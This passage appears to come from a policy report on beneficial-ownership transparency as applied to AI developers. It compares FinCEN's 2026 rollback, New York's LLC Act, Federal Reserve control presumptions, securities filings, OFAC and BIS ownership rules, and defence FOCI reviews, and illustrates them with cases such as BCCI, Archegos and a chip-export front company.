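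FinCEN also argued that foreign companies pose greater risks to national security, and that banks will still ask corporate customers about their owners when they open an account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the change "a victory for common sense" in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

Critics reply that criminals use American shell companies because nobody asks who owns them. Transparency International U.S.'s *Treasury Rule Enables Drug Cartels and Corrupt Officials to Launder Money* (2026) gives the example of the Zheng organisation, which used front companies in Massachusetts to receive and redistribute fentanyl. In the FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections*, the head of the National District Attorneys Association says the rule has "significantly hindered"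 prosecutors. The Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the risks from domestic shell companies need to be addressed because the exemption is so broad.

FinCEN did not really dispute that the reports had value. It acknowledged in its interim rule that the Treasury's own risk assessment had named the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness. It had weighed a detailed estimate of the costs against the value of the lost reports, which it acknowledged it had not yet been able to estimate.

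Cost is a good argument for exempting a corner shop with a single owner. But FinCEN estimated in 2022 that reporting would cost a company with a simple structure only about 85 dollars. Much of the average cost came from companies with complicated ownership, where investigators most need help. Exempting only simple companies would have spared most businesses the trouble of reporting and kept the more useful reports.

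Foreign owners can also easily avoid reporting by forming a company in the United States. A Cayman company that registers in Texas must report its foreign owners. If the same owners form a Delaware LLC instead, they have nothing to report, because the exemption depends on where the company was formed, not on who owns it.

On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon to overturn both rules. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* summarises their central argument, that FinCEN exceeded its authority by exempting nearly every entity Congress meant to cover. The exemption clause helps the Treasury because it sets no limit on the size of an exempt class. But the states' reading makes better sense of the Act as a whole, since Congress is unlikely to have written 23 detailed exemptions if it expected the Treasury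 to exempt every American company.

The Treasury may also have a procedural problem. GAO concluded in *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) that FinCEN had no valid basis for skipping the usual 60-day wait after publishing a major rule. A court could require that wait without overturning the exemption.

### Deleting the reports

FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before it exempted those companies from reporting. Citing privacy and the risk of hacking, it now plans to delete the reports all at once, along with the details of any individual it reasonably believes to be a US person. It does not expect to delete information in filings made after 10 February 2027.

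Federal agencies need permission from the National Archives to destroy records. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, reports that public comments on FinCEN's request closed on 30 November and that the Archives had announced no decision. The states have asked the court in Oregon to stop the deletion while their case proceeds. Sidley says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting the records.

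After the deletion, a new administration could end the exemption and order companies to file again, but it could not recover the names of people who had owned a company in 2024 and since sold or dissolved it.

FATF (2026) published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December, based on a visit in March. According to Pycraft, FATF gave the country the lowest grade for the effectiveness of its ownership transparency, the same as in 2016, but rated nine of eleven areas of the wider system high or substantial. The assessors found that the United States does not check the information companies submit and had not shown that the narrower scope matched the risks. They also found that American authorities can identify owners in complex investigations but lack timely access to ownership information for routine work. The United States has three years to act on FATF's main recommendations, which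 include ending the exemption for US persons.

### What New York's LLC Transparency Act still covers

New York passed its own register law in 2023, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It was to cover LLCs formed in New York and LLCs formed elsewhere that registered to do business in the state. The state would keep the information confidential.

The New York Act took its main definitions from the federal one, so when FinCEN narrowed "reporting company" in 2025, New York's law covered fewer companies as well. The state legislature passed a bill to give New York its own definitions, but Governor Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. Pillsbury (2026) describes the law's resulting scope as more limited than the state had intended.

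The law now covers only LLCs formed outside the United States that have registered in New York. "Foreign" in this law means from another country, though state company law often uses the word for an LLC from another state, such as Delaware. Companies that registered before 2026 have until the end of this year to file, and those that register later have 30 days. The state can fine a late filer up to 500 dollars a day.

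The Act barely affects AI developers. It never applied to corporations, and it no longer applies to the Delaware and Wyoming LLCs that hold their data centres and shares. New York's separate ownership filing for large frontier developers, which starts in January, is much more likely to produce useful names.

### An AI developer, its subsidiary and an offshore investor

Suppose developer D is a privately held Delaware corporation with 1,000 employees and $2 billion in American sales. It wholly owns a Wyoming LLC that holds a data centre site in the United States. A Cayman Islands company owns 4.7% of D's shares, and one non-American person owns the Cayman company.

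| Register | Developer D | Wyoming LLC | Cayman company |
|---|---|---|---|
| British companies | Outside, but any British subsidiary must trace control through D | Outside | Outside |
| Foreign owners of British land | Only if it owns land there | Only if it owns land there | Only if it owns land there |
| EU, from 2027 | If it buys land there, and in some other cases | If it buys land there, and in some other cases | If it buys land there, and in some other cases |
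| United States, original Act | Exempt as a large operating company | Exempt as a subsidiary | Only if it registers in a state |
| United States, since August 2026 | Exempt | Exempt | Only if it registers in a state |
| New York LLC Act | Outside | Outside | Only if it is an LLC and registers in New York |

No American register would ever have named the people behind D or its subsidiary. If D opened a British subsidiary, that company would have to trace its ownership through D and the holding company to P, and its entry in the British register would be public. That entry could be the best official source on who controls D, though its accuracy would depend on the subsidiary's honesty. If D went public, the subsidiary could name D instead, and the entry would no longer show P.

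The American rules do not cover the Cayman company because a company that only buys shares does not usually have to register with a state. Its owner has less than 25% of D, so an ownership test applied to D would not identify the owner either. If the owner had used a Delaware LLC, the LLC would have had to report under the original Act, but under the August rule it does not. HAL9001 Partners Fund I is a Delaware LLC whose ultimate owners remained unknown after the SpaceX investor list became public. Unless an exemption applied, it should have reported its owners to FinCEN by early 2025. If it did, that report is now due for deletion.

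Foreign investment funds had lighter duties from the start. A foreign fund that registers in a state and would otherwise qualify for the exemption for pooled investment vehicles has to report only the person with the greatest authority over its strategy. McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026) explains that, under the final rule, the fund can ignore US persons and report nobody if no one else has substantial control. Since funds don't have to report their investors, the rule could help an investigator find out who votes the shares a fund holds, but not whose money bought them.

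An investigator who wanted to identify the owner of the Cayman company would need the Cayman Islands' own register, which has a 25% threshold. Cayman authorities can search it, and since 2025 journalists and some others have been able to apply for access if they can show a legitimate interest. The single owner of an ordinary company should be listed. A fund registered with the Cayman financial regulator can instead give the contact details of a licensed administrator, who must supply the owners' names if the authorities ask.

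## How banking, securities and sanctions rules look through ownership layers

In most ownership registers, each company reports on itself. Bank supervisors, securities regulators and export officials instead start from a bank, a listed company or a shipment of chips and trace who is behind it. Their look-through rules add together holdings that an owner has split among several entities, and some also count board seats and contracts. Legislators did not write these rules for AI developers, but regulators have had decades to learn how people get around them.

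### Bank control

A company needs approval from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, before it takes control of a bank. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company has control if it owns or can vote at least 25% of any class of voting shares, or if it controls the election of a majority of the directors. An investor could still direct a bank's policies without meeting either test, so in 1970 Congress extended the definition of control to include any company that exercises a "controlling influence" over a bank's management or policies.

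The 25% test covers shares that a company holds indirectly or "through one or more other persons". If developer D were a bank and investor S were a company, S would control D under this test, because its six vehicles hold 4.7% each, or 28.2% in total.

Controlling influence is harder to define. The Federal Reserve can find it even when an investor cannot dictate a bank's decisions, and a federal appeals court described the standard as "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) set out presumptions to make the agency's decisions more predictable. The more votes an investor has, the fewer other ties it can have before the Federal Reserve presumes control.

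| Share of any voting class | Ties to the board or management | Business with the investor, as a share of the bank's annual revenue or expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | A quarter of the board, the chief executive, or two senior managers | 10% or more |
| 10% or more | More than a quarter of a committee that can bind the bank | 5% or more, or any business not on market terms |
| 15% or more | The chair of the board, or one senior manager | 2% or more |
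| 25% or more | None needed | None needed |

Any one of the ties in a row of the table is enough for the Federal Reserve to presume control. Suppose an investor has 9.9% of a bank's votes and supplies services that make up 8% of the bank's expenses. The Federal Reserve would not presume control, because the limit at that level is 10%. If the investor bought another 0.1% of the votes, the limit would fall to 5% and the same contract would trigger the presumption. For an investor with 5% or more of the votes, a contractual right to block major decisions also triggers it.

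Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), some presumptions of control do not depend on votes. They cover an investor that holds a third of a company's total equity, consolidates the company in its accounts, or manages it as a general partner. The fund manager P's general partner would therefore be presumed to control the fund, even though P put in only 1% of the money.

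Bank investors objected that the business thresholds were too low and would discourage investment in young technology companies. They also argued that a supplier that is a large expense for a bank has little power over it, unless the bank would struggle to replace the supplier. Other commenters feared that the new rule would let companies gain influence over banks without supervision. The Federal Reserve kept the percentages but measured them only against the finances of the company in which the investor holds a stake, because a contract that matters only to the investor gives the investor a motive to interfere but little leverage.

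An investor that receives a preliminary finding of control has 30 days to end the relationship, apply for approval or contest the finding. According to the law firm Goodwin (2020), such proceedings are rare because investors treat the presumptions as firm limits and design their deals to stay below them. This saves time, but it also lets investors know exactly how much influence they can have without supervision.

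A company that controls a bank must report its ownership and structure to the Federal Reserve. The *FR Y-6 Annual Report of Holding Companies* collects an organisation chart and the names, stakes and business interests of principal shareholders, directors and executives. The public can request it, though a company may ask for confidential treatment. A second form, the *FR Y-10*, records changes in the group's structure.

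### How BCCI secretly bought an American bank

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg, a major subsidiary in the Cayman Islands and branches around the world. In the late 1970s it wanted to buy Financial General Bankshares, a banking group in Washington, but did not expect American regulators to approve.

The Federal Reserve (1991) charged that BCCI used its customers as nominees. Between December 1977 and February 1978, BCCI bought almost 20% of Financial General in the names of four clients, each with slightly less than 5%. In a January 1978 telex, BCCI officials mentioned an "intention to acquire control" and the need to keep each stake below 5%.

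The clients' holding company then applied to buy the whole group. It told the Federal Reserve in 1980 that BCCI would own none of the shares and was not paying for them. Officials asked for evidence, and banks and accountants confirmed that the investors were rich enough to use their own money. In fact, BCCI had lent money to many of the shareholders and promised in side agreements not to ask for it back. It also held blank share-transfer forms signed by the nominees, had the power to vote the shares, and paid them fees. When the purchase went through in 1982, BCCI owned at least 25% of the holding company. By 1991 it controlled about 60%.

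The law already covered this arrangement, since BCCI was acting through other people. The Federal Reserve did not have the side agreements, some of which BCCI's two top executives kept in their private offices abroad. GAO's *Initial Assessment of Certain BCCI Activities in the U.S.* (1992) found that BCCI's structure had also left no national supervisor responsible for the whole group. BCCI's auditor did not see evidence of the nominee agreements until November 1990, when it gained access to files in Abu Dhabi. In a December 1991 plea agreement, the officials winding up the bank admitted the secret ownership.

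*The Regulators*, part of a Senate investigation of BCCI, argued that the bank's mistakes during the takeover had given "obvious warnings". Financial General had sued BCCI in February 1978, more than two years before regulators received those assurances. An independent check on who had financed the shares might have helped, but a lower ownership threshold would not have.

### The 5% filing in securities law

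Under securities law, anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5% of a registered class of a company's voting shares must report it to the SEC, which publishes the report so that other investors know when someone is building up a large stake. A beneficial owner under this rule is any person or company with the power to vote the shares or decide when to sell them, including one that shares that power or has it through a contract.

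This test is good at finding control within a fund. A fund manager who decides how to vote the shares has to file, however small his or her own investment, while a passive investor in the fund usually does not. Shares that a person can acquire within 60 days, for example through an option, also count. When several investors agree to buy, hold, vote or sell shares together, the law treats them as a group and adds up their holdings. Three funds with 2% each would have to file if they had agreed to vote together, but not if they had reached the same view separately.

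An investor who wants to influence the company files Schedule 13D, which lists the investor's name, the source of the money, the purpose of the purchase and any contracts about the shares. Passive investors can use a shorter form, Schedule 13G. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) shortened the deadlines for both, and a first Schedule 13D is now due within five business days instead of ten days.

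These duties begin only when a company registers a class of shares with the SEC, usually because it is listing them or has a very large number of shareholders. An investor could buy 30% of a typical private AI developer without filing anything under this rule. OpenAI's investors still have no duty to file under it, and Anthropic's had none until its offering. Even at a listed developer, non-voting shares can fall outside the rule, so a company with a large stake in them may be named only in the developer's own disclosures.

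### Archegos and exposure without shares

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 showed that an investor can have a very large interest in a listed company without owning many of its shares. Archegos managed the fortune of one investor, Bill Hwang, and made most of its bets through contracts with banks called total return swaps. Archegos paid the bank a financing fee and covered the loss if a share fell, and the bank paid Archegos the gain if it rose.

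The banks usually bought the shares to offset their risk on the swaps. Because the banks owned the shares and held the votes, Archegos did not have to report the positions. The SEC later alleged that Archegos switched from shares to swaps as its holdings approached 5% of a company's shares. At its peak, Archegos had about $36 billion of its own money and about $160 billion of exposure, including the equivalent of roughly half of the freely traded shares of the media company ViacomCBS.

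Each bank knew about its own swaps but not the full extent of the others'. When ViacomCBS's share price fell, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for more collateral, and the banks' share sales pushed prices down further. The banks lost more than $10 billion. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, partly because Archegos had lied to the banks about its positions. Using swaps to stay off the public record was not in itself a crime.

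The SEC's 2023 amendments clarified that investors who file Schedule 13D must disclose their derivatives, including swaps that pay out only in cash. But an investor who holds only ordinary cash swaps may not have to file. A swap can count as beneficial ownership if it comes with power over the shares or is part of a plan to evade the filing rule. In 2008, a federal judge found that a hedge fund had used swaps as part of such a plan in its campaign against the railway company CSX, but the appeals court judges later disagreed about how to treat the swaps.

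Archegos had economic interest without votes, the reverse of P's position. This is probably the less serious gap for AI oversight, because someone who only profits from a developer's shares cannot order it to release a model. Swaps matter more if the investor can persuade the bank to vote the way the investor wants, or can end the swap and acquire the shares just before a vote.

### Legal entity identifiers

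When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators also struggled to add up exposures, and its trading partners could not quickly work out which of its thousands of entities owed them money. In response, the major economies backed a global system of legal entity identifiers (LEIs). An LEI is a 20-character code that identifies one company, fund or other entity and stays the same if the entity changes its name. Anyone can search the database for free.

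Getting a legal entity identifier (LEI) does not depend on any ownership threshold. Entities need one mainly because financial rules require it, for example to trade derivatives. An applicant gives its name, address and registration details to an authorised issuer, which checks them against official records. The entity must renew its entry every year and, since 2017, has also had to report two parents. The direct parent is the nearest company above it that includes it in consolidated accounts, and the ultimate parent is the highest one that does.

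The LEI system therefore relies on accounting consolidation to identify parent companies instead of calculating ownership itself. This helps because auditors have often already checked the consolidation, every country can use the same rule, and no one has to negotiate over what "control" means. If MZX Tech has an LEI, for example, its record should lead to SpaceX, because SpaceX consolidates xAI and its subsidiaries.

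The same method would miss Meta's connection to the Hyperion venture. Meta runs the site and bears much of the risk, but it does not consolidate the venture, so a correct LEI record would not name it as a parent. On the other side, the chain of recorded parents could stop at Beignet, the holding company for Blue Owl's 80%, because investment funds commonly report their holdings at market value instead of consolidating them.

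An entity may also report that it has no parent to name, or that the information is not public. People cannot be parents in this system, so a company that Liang Wenfeng or P controlled personally would report an exception instead of a name. The Federal Reserve treats consolidation more cautiously. It presumes that a company controls any company it consolidates, but it may also find control where there is no consolidation.

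### The Treasury's 50% rule

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a sanctions list of "blocked" people and companies. Americans must freeze their property and may not do business with them. OFAC's 50% rule extends these restrictions to any entity in which blocked persons directly or indirectly own a stake of 50% or more, even if the entity is not on the list. Since 2014 OFAC has added together the stakes of different blocked owners, so the rule covers a company in which two unrelated blocked people each own 25%.

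OFAC checks at each level of a chain whether blocked persons own at least half of the entity. If they do, that entity is itself blocked, and its whole stake in the next company counts as blocked ownership. The EU, by contrast, will multiply stakes down the chain for its ownership registers.

If OFAC blocked the passive investor who supplied 70% of the fund's money, developer D would be blocked too. The fund would be blocked because the investor's share is more than half. The fund owns 60% of the holding company, which owns 60% of D, so both would also be blocked. D's American customers would have to stop dealing with it, even though the investor has only a 25.2% economic interest in D and no say in its decisions.

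If OFAC blocked P instead, D would not be blocked automatically, because the 50% rule measures ownership. P directs 60% of D's votes but owns only 1% of the fund. Americans could not sign a contract with P or its general partner, but they could still deal with D. The rule would also not cover someone who controlled a developer through shares with extra votes, a management contract or a veto. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can elect a majority of the company's board but has no economic stake for such a rule to measure.

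OFAC advises caution when a blocked person controls a company without owning half of it, and it can also block the company by name. It did this in 2018 to En+, a Russian energy and metals group that the businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled. It lifted the sanctions in 2019 after he cut his stake from about 70% to below 45%, but it also required limits on his votes and a majority of independent directors. These terms took months to negotiate, which would be impractical for every company a bank or exporter deals with.

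The 50% rule does not create a register of owners. A business that finds that it holds blocked property must freeze the property and report it to OFAC within ten business days, so each business has to investigate its own customers.

### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, used to apply a much narrower test. It keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive specified American goods and technology. The list did not cover a listed organisation's legally distinct subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too.

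Chinese technology groups could therefore obtain an unrestricted company by registering a new subsidiary. In October 2023 BIS listed Shanghai Biren Technology, which designs AI chips, and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries. Kharon, a company that sells ownership research, found that Biren later formed two more, Shanghai Biren Semiconductor Technology and Shanghai Aoyan Technology. Both list chip design among their activities, and a year and a half later neither was under American restrictions. The AI developer Zhipu set up a wholly owned subsidiary with 450 million yuan of capital about five weeks after BIS listed Zhipu itself. Kharon does not show that any of the three new subsidiaries bought restricted technology, and a growing company may have other reasons to form them.

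In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which applied a version of the 50% rule to the Entity List and two other lists. *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that BIS would add up the stakes of owners on different lists. A company owned 20%, 20% and 10% by three parties, each on a different list, would reach the threshold. It would then face the strictest restrictions that applied to any of the three, even if those restrictions applied only to the owner with 10%.

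BIS, like OFAC, chose to measure ownership rather than control, which is hard for exporters to assess. An exporter that breaks the rules can be liable even if it did not know who the owner was, so it needs a test it can apply from documents. But it may not be able to get those documents. Gibson Dunn points out that Russia has let some companies withhold information about their affiliates since 2022. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that had reason to suspect a listed owner would have to establish what percentage that owner held or apply for a licence. Significant minority ownership or shared directors would be a warning sign, but would not bring the buyer under the rule.

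Owners can also transfer their shares. Kharon describes a British businessman on the Entity List who transferred several companies to relatives and associates, one of them two days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule. He had denied knowing about the procurement scheme that led to his listing. Such transfers may be genuine, but company records alone cannot show whether the former owner still directs the company.

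The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to trade negotiations with China. The rule will return next month unless BIS acts again.

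In the meantime, companies such as Biren's newer subsidiaries do not fall under a listed parent's restrictions just because the parent owns them. Using an unlisted company as a front for a listed one is still illegal, but the government has to show that the company was acting as a front. Under the Affiliates Rule, 50% ownership would have been enough for the restrictions to apply.

### Buying chips through a front company

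In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a federal indictment in Florida that describes a simpler way to get AI chips to China. Prosecutors accused four people of using Janford Realtor LLC, a Tampa company, to buy Nvidia processors and export them without a licence. Two of the accused owned and controlled the company, which had never taken part in a property deal despite its name.

According to the indictment, the group sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more planned shipments, which would have included ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips. The goods went through Malaysia and Thailand, and more than $3.8 million came from China to pay for the scheme.

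The Affiliates Rule would probably not have stopped these purchases. It covers only foreign affiliates, and Janford was an American company whose alleged owners were individuals, not a listed Chinese group. A supplier that correctly identified the owners would still not have known where the chips were going. A property company's order for AI processors and the source of its money would have been more useful warnings.

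BIS has since tightened its controls on destinations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion. The licence requirement does not apply to qualifying buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States.

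A Chinese company can also use chips abroad by renting computing power from a foreign data centre. The new rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions this way, according to BIS (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and linked data centres count together.

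This test looks through a chain of companies without using an ownership percentage. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is covered however many companies lie between them. A Singapore company with no parent, whose largest investors are Chinese funds with 30% each, is a harder case. It might fall outside the rule even if those funds jointly chose its management, depending on how BIS decides who the ultimate parent is.

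### One investor under all four methods

Suppose a cloud company, C, owns 12% of a developer's voting shares and appoints one of its seven directors. The developer also spends 40% of its annual budget on computing power from C. Nobody else has any connection to C.

| Method | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank control, if the developer were a bank | Presumption that C has control | Cutting the contract to less than 5% of the developer's expenses |
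| The 5% securities filing | C must file if the developer is listed | Keeping the developer private |
| Legal entity identifiers | The developer's record does not name C as a parent | C consolidating the developer in its accounts |
| Treasury's 50% rule, if C were blocked | The developer is not blocked | Other blocked owners holding another 38% |

Of the four methods, only the Federal Reserve's would treat C as a possible controller. The cloud contract would trigger the presumption of control because it far exceeds 5% of expenses, the limit for an investor with at least 10% of the votes. The director would not trigger it, since one seat out of seven is less than a quarter of the board. C could try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the developer could easily switch suppliers.

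The securities filing would publicly disclose C's name, stake and plans for the company, but it would have to include the cloud contract's terms only if they affected the shares. The developer might have to file the contract itself. Under the Federal Register's *Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act Disclosure Correction* (2026), the rules on company insiders cover directors and anyone with more than 10% of a registered class, so C and its director would normally have to report their trades in the shares. A regulator could not tell from these disclosures whether C could influence a decision about a model.

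If OFAC blocked C, the developer would have to stop buying from it, because the contract would be with a blocked company. The developer could suddenly lose a supplier that accounts for 40% of its budget, but it would remain free to deal with everyone else, because the 50% rule does not take C's leverage over the developer into account.

Even the Federal Reserve's tiers would not cover some powerful suppliers. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but has no general voting rights. Each tier starts with at least 5% of a class of voting shares, and Amazon's stake would be below a third of total equity even if it converted all its notes. If Anthropic were a bank, Amazon would probably avoid the presumptions of control. But the Federal Reserve reserved the right to examine business relationships that are "difficult to replace and are necessary for core functions",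 and a contract for the chips that train a developer's models could fit that description even if the supplier owned no shares.

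## How defence contracting screens owners and investors

A company that wants to handle classified information for the American government must pass a review of its foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and may have to change how it is governed to do so. Security agencies apply a similarly broad test to the Federal Reserve's, which considers an investor's votes, board seats and contracts when judging who could influence a bank, but they look only for influence from abroad.

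The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines a company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. The power can come from a shareholding, with no minimum percentage, from a contract, or from a say in choosing even one director. It counts even if the foreign interest has never used it.

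### What a contractor must disclose

The review starts with the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), better known as Standard Form 328. The contractor answers nine yes-or-no questions and supplies supporting documents.

| Subject | When the contractor must answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| Its owners | A foreign person directly or indirectly owns 5% or more of any class of its shares or other interests |
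| Its foreign holdings | It owns 10% or more of a foreign business |
| Its directors and managers | Any of them is a foreign person |
| Power over its decisions | A foreign person could choose its directors or managers, or control any of its decisions |
| Contracts | It has any contract, side letter or other arrangement with a foreign person |
| Debt | It owes money or has other obligations to a foreign person |
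| Revenue | One foreign person supplies 5% or more of its revenue or net income, or all foreign persons together supply 15% |
| Outside posts | One of its managers also works for or represents a foreign person |
| Anything else | Other facts suggest that a foreign person could influence it and harm its government work |

The form still had nine questions after a revision in February 2026, according to Jones, in *FOCI and the SF-328*.

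Answering "yes" does not disqualify a contractor, and almost any international business would have to answer "yes" to the question about contracts. A contractor that answers "yes" on ownership must supply shareholder agreements, each owner's share of the votes and of the equity, and a chart of every entity above it. If different people own and control the contractor, it must chart both structures. For a trust, it must name the trustees, the beneficiaries and whoever put in the assets.

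These rules would work well on developer D from the earlier example. If the fund manager P were foreign, D would have to disclose P's power over its board, even though P's economic interest is only 0.36%. If investor S were foreign and held 28.2% of D through six Delaware LLCs, D would have to report that stake too, because the form treats any entity that a foreign person controls as foreign and the contractor must add together the holdings of affiliated entities. FinCEN's current rules, by contrast, require nothing from a Delaware LLC with foreign owners.

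D would also have to explain the covenants in any foreign loan, state how much of the company the lender would own if it converted the debt into shares, and disclose any term that lets an outsider take over D's operations. People outside the company can rarely see these terms.

But D can disclose only what it knows. If one of its American shareholders is an SPV with foreign investors further up the chain, D might honestly answer "no" to the ownership question. A company representative must sign the form in front of a witness, and knowingly making a false statement on it is a crime, but neither safeguard helps when the company does not know who its investors are.

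### From the review to a decision

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles these reviews for the Defense Department. It weighs the contractor's answers along with factors such as the contractor's record of obeying security and export laws, the sensitivity of the information it would receive, and any stake a foreign government holds. The agency considers every parent company in the ownership chain, not just the immediate one.

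If DCSA finds FOCI, the company cannot access classified information until it puts suitable protections in place. A company that already has a clearance may be able to keep it while it negotiates these protections, if no classified information seems to be at risk. If the company does not negotiate in good faith, or no protection would be enough, DCSA moves to end its eligibility. In exceptional cases, a government customer can request limited access for a company that will not accept the protections, but the customer must show a compelling need and accept the risk.

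A company that refuses loses its classified work but can keep its other customers. The FOCI rules do not force its owners to sell their shares.

The review continues after approval. Contractors must update the form after a material change and explain how their foreign ties have changed. Those with a protective agreement must also report on compliance every year, and DCSA meets at least annually with the people overseeing the stricter agreements. This monitoring takes a lot of work. In GAO's *Defense Procurement* (2019), officials at DCSA's predecessor said that they monitored 13,000 facilities and that some problems had taken one to two years to resolve.

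### Five remedies for foreign ownership

If foreign influence comes from a loan or a large customer, a contractor can renegotiate the loan, find other customers or move its classified work into a separate unit. The table lists the five standard remedies for foreign ownership, from mildest to most severe, with examples based on DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Remedy | Typical situation | What the foreign owner can still do |
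|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A British investor has 10% of the votes but cannot appoint a director | Keep and vote the shares, but not hold a post that could influence classified work |
| Security control agreement | A Danish company has 25% of the votes and can appoint a director, but does not control the contractor | Have a director on the board and a voice in the business |
| Special security agreement | A foreign company controls the contractor | Have directors on the board, but not a majority, and a voice in the business |
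| Proxy agreement | A foreign company controls the contractor | Keep legal title and the economic interest, and approve or refuse five kinds of major decision |
| Voting trust | A foreign company controls the contractor | Keep the economic interest and the same five approvals, but not legal title |

In a board resolution, the contractor identifies its foreign shareholders and certifies that it can keep them away from classified information. The two kinds of security agreement add outside directors, who must be American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its foreign owner. Under a special security agreement, a board might have three outside directors, two cleared officers of the company and two representatives of the owner, whom the other five could outvote. A committee of the cleared directors oversees classified work and decides how much notice the owner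 must give before visiting.

A proxy agreement removes the owner from all day-to-day decisions. DCSA approves three Americans with security clearances, who join the board and cast the owner's votes. They need the owner's consent only to sell a substantial part of the company's assets, pledge its shares, merge or reorganise it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. The company must also be able to survive as a business without its owner. A voting trust works almost the same way, except that the owner gives the trustees legal title to its shares.

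Contractors under the strictest remedies, proxy agreements and voting trusts, have the most freedom to access classified information. They do not need a national interest determination, a further government finding that a company with a special security agreement may need before it can see top secret and certain other sensitive information.

Proxy agreements and voting trusts deliberately separate control from economic interest, as many of the structures in earlier sections do. DCSA approves both the agreement and the people who will cast the votes, so these arrangements do not conceal control from the government.

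### GAO's study of contractors with hidden owners

Most defence contracts involve much less checking. Since November 2014, companies bidding for federal contracts have generally had to report their immediate owner and their highest-level owner in a government database. Both can be companies, so the database need not contain any person's name. Defense Department officials told GAO that they did not verify this information for most purchases, and subcontractors did not have to register.

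GAO examined 32 fraud cases, decided or settled between 2012 and 2018, to find out how contractors exploited this. In 20 of them, companies used figurehead owners to pretend to qualify for contracts reserved for small businesses with particular kinds of owner, such as disabled veterans. One scheme used a veteran and an economically disadvantaged person as figureheads to win more than $200 million of work for companies that someone else controlled.

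In four cases closer to the concerns of a FOCI review, people set up American shell companies to win contracts reserved for domestic manufacturers, then had the parts made abroad. One foreign manufacturer supplied defective parts that led to the grounding of at least 47 fighter aircraft. Three of the companies also illegally sent military drawings or blueprints to other countries.

Other contractors used hidden ownership to overcharge. One bought goods through a company its owners had created, which added false markups that cost the Defense Department $48 million. The contractor and a related company agreed to pay $434 million in criminal penalties and a settlement. Four cases involved shell subcontractors that billed for work they had not done. In another, a man the government had banned from contracting formed three new companies under invented names and the names of relatives, and received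 about $2.8 million.

GAO also looked for signs of common ownership among companies bidding for the same work. In about 2,700 requests for bids from 2015 to 2017, it found at least 16 bidders with a possible link to a rival. Two of them shared a chief executive, management team and address, but neither had reported an owner. These links did not prove fraud, and GAO thought they probably had not affected prices because other companies had also bid.

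GAO's study shows how hidden ownership can help a contractor commit fraud, but not how often this happens. GAO could examine only schemes that someone had discovered, often through a whistleblower, a lawsuit or a faulty part. In another example, from 2018, the Defense Department learned that a contractor was foreign-owned only after another party challenged the award.

GAO recommended that the department include contractor ownership in its assessment of fraud risks. The department agreed and later produced guidance on the warning signs, and GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented. The remedy was modest because it did not require contractors to name the people who owned them.

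### Section 847 and unclassified contracts

Congress went further in section 847 of the defence authorisation act for 2020. The section applies to companies with Defense Department contracts or subcontracts above $5 million, even if the work is unclassified. They must disclose their beneficial ownership and any foreign ownership, control or influence to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, keep the information up to date and reduce any risk the agency finds.

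Almost seven years later, the main contracting rule still does not appear to be in force. The department issued an internal policy in May 2024, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Preparing for DoD's Upcoming DFARS Rule on Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Vetting*. It proposed the rule in the Federal Register on 7 May 2026, and public comments closed on 6 July. Covington, in *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), expected a final version later in 2026, but the department does not appear to have issued one yet.

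Under the proposal, officials could not award or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's database listed the company as eligible. A contractor would have 90 days to put any required protections in place. If a later change might bring it or a subcontractor under FOCI, it would have to report the new owner's name within three business days.

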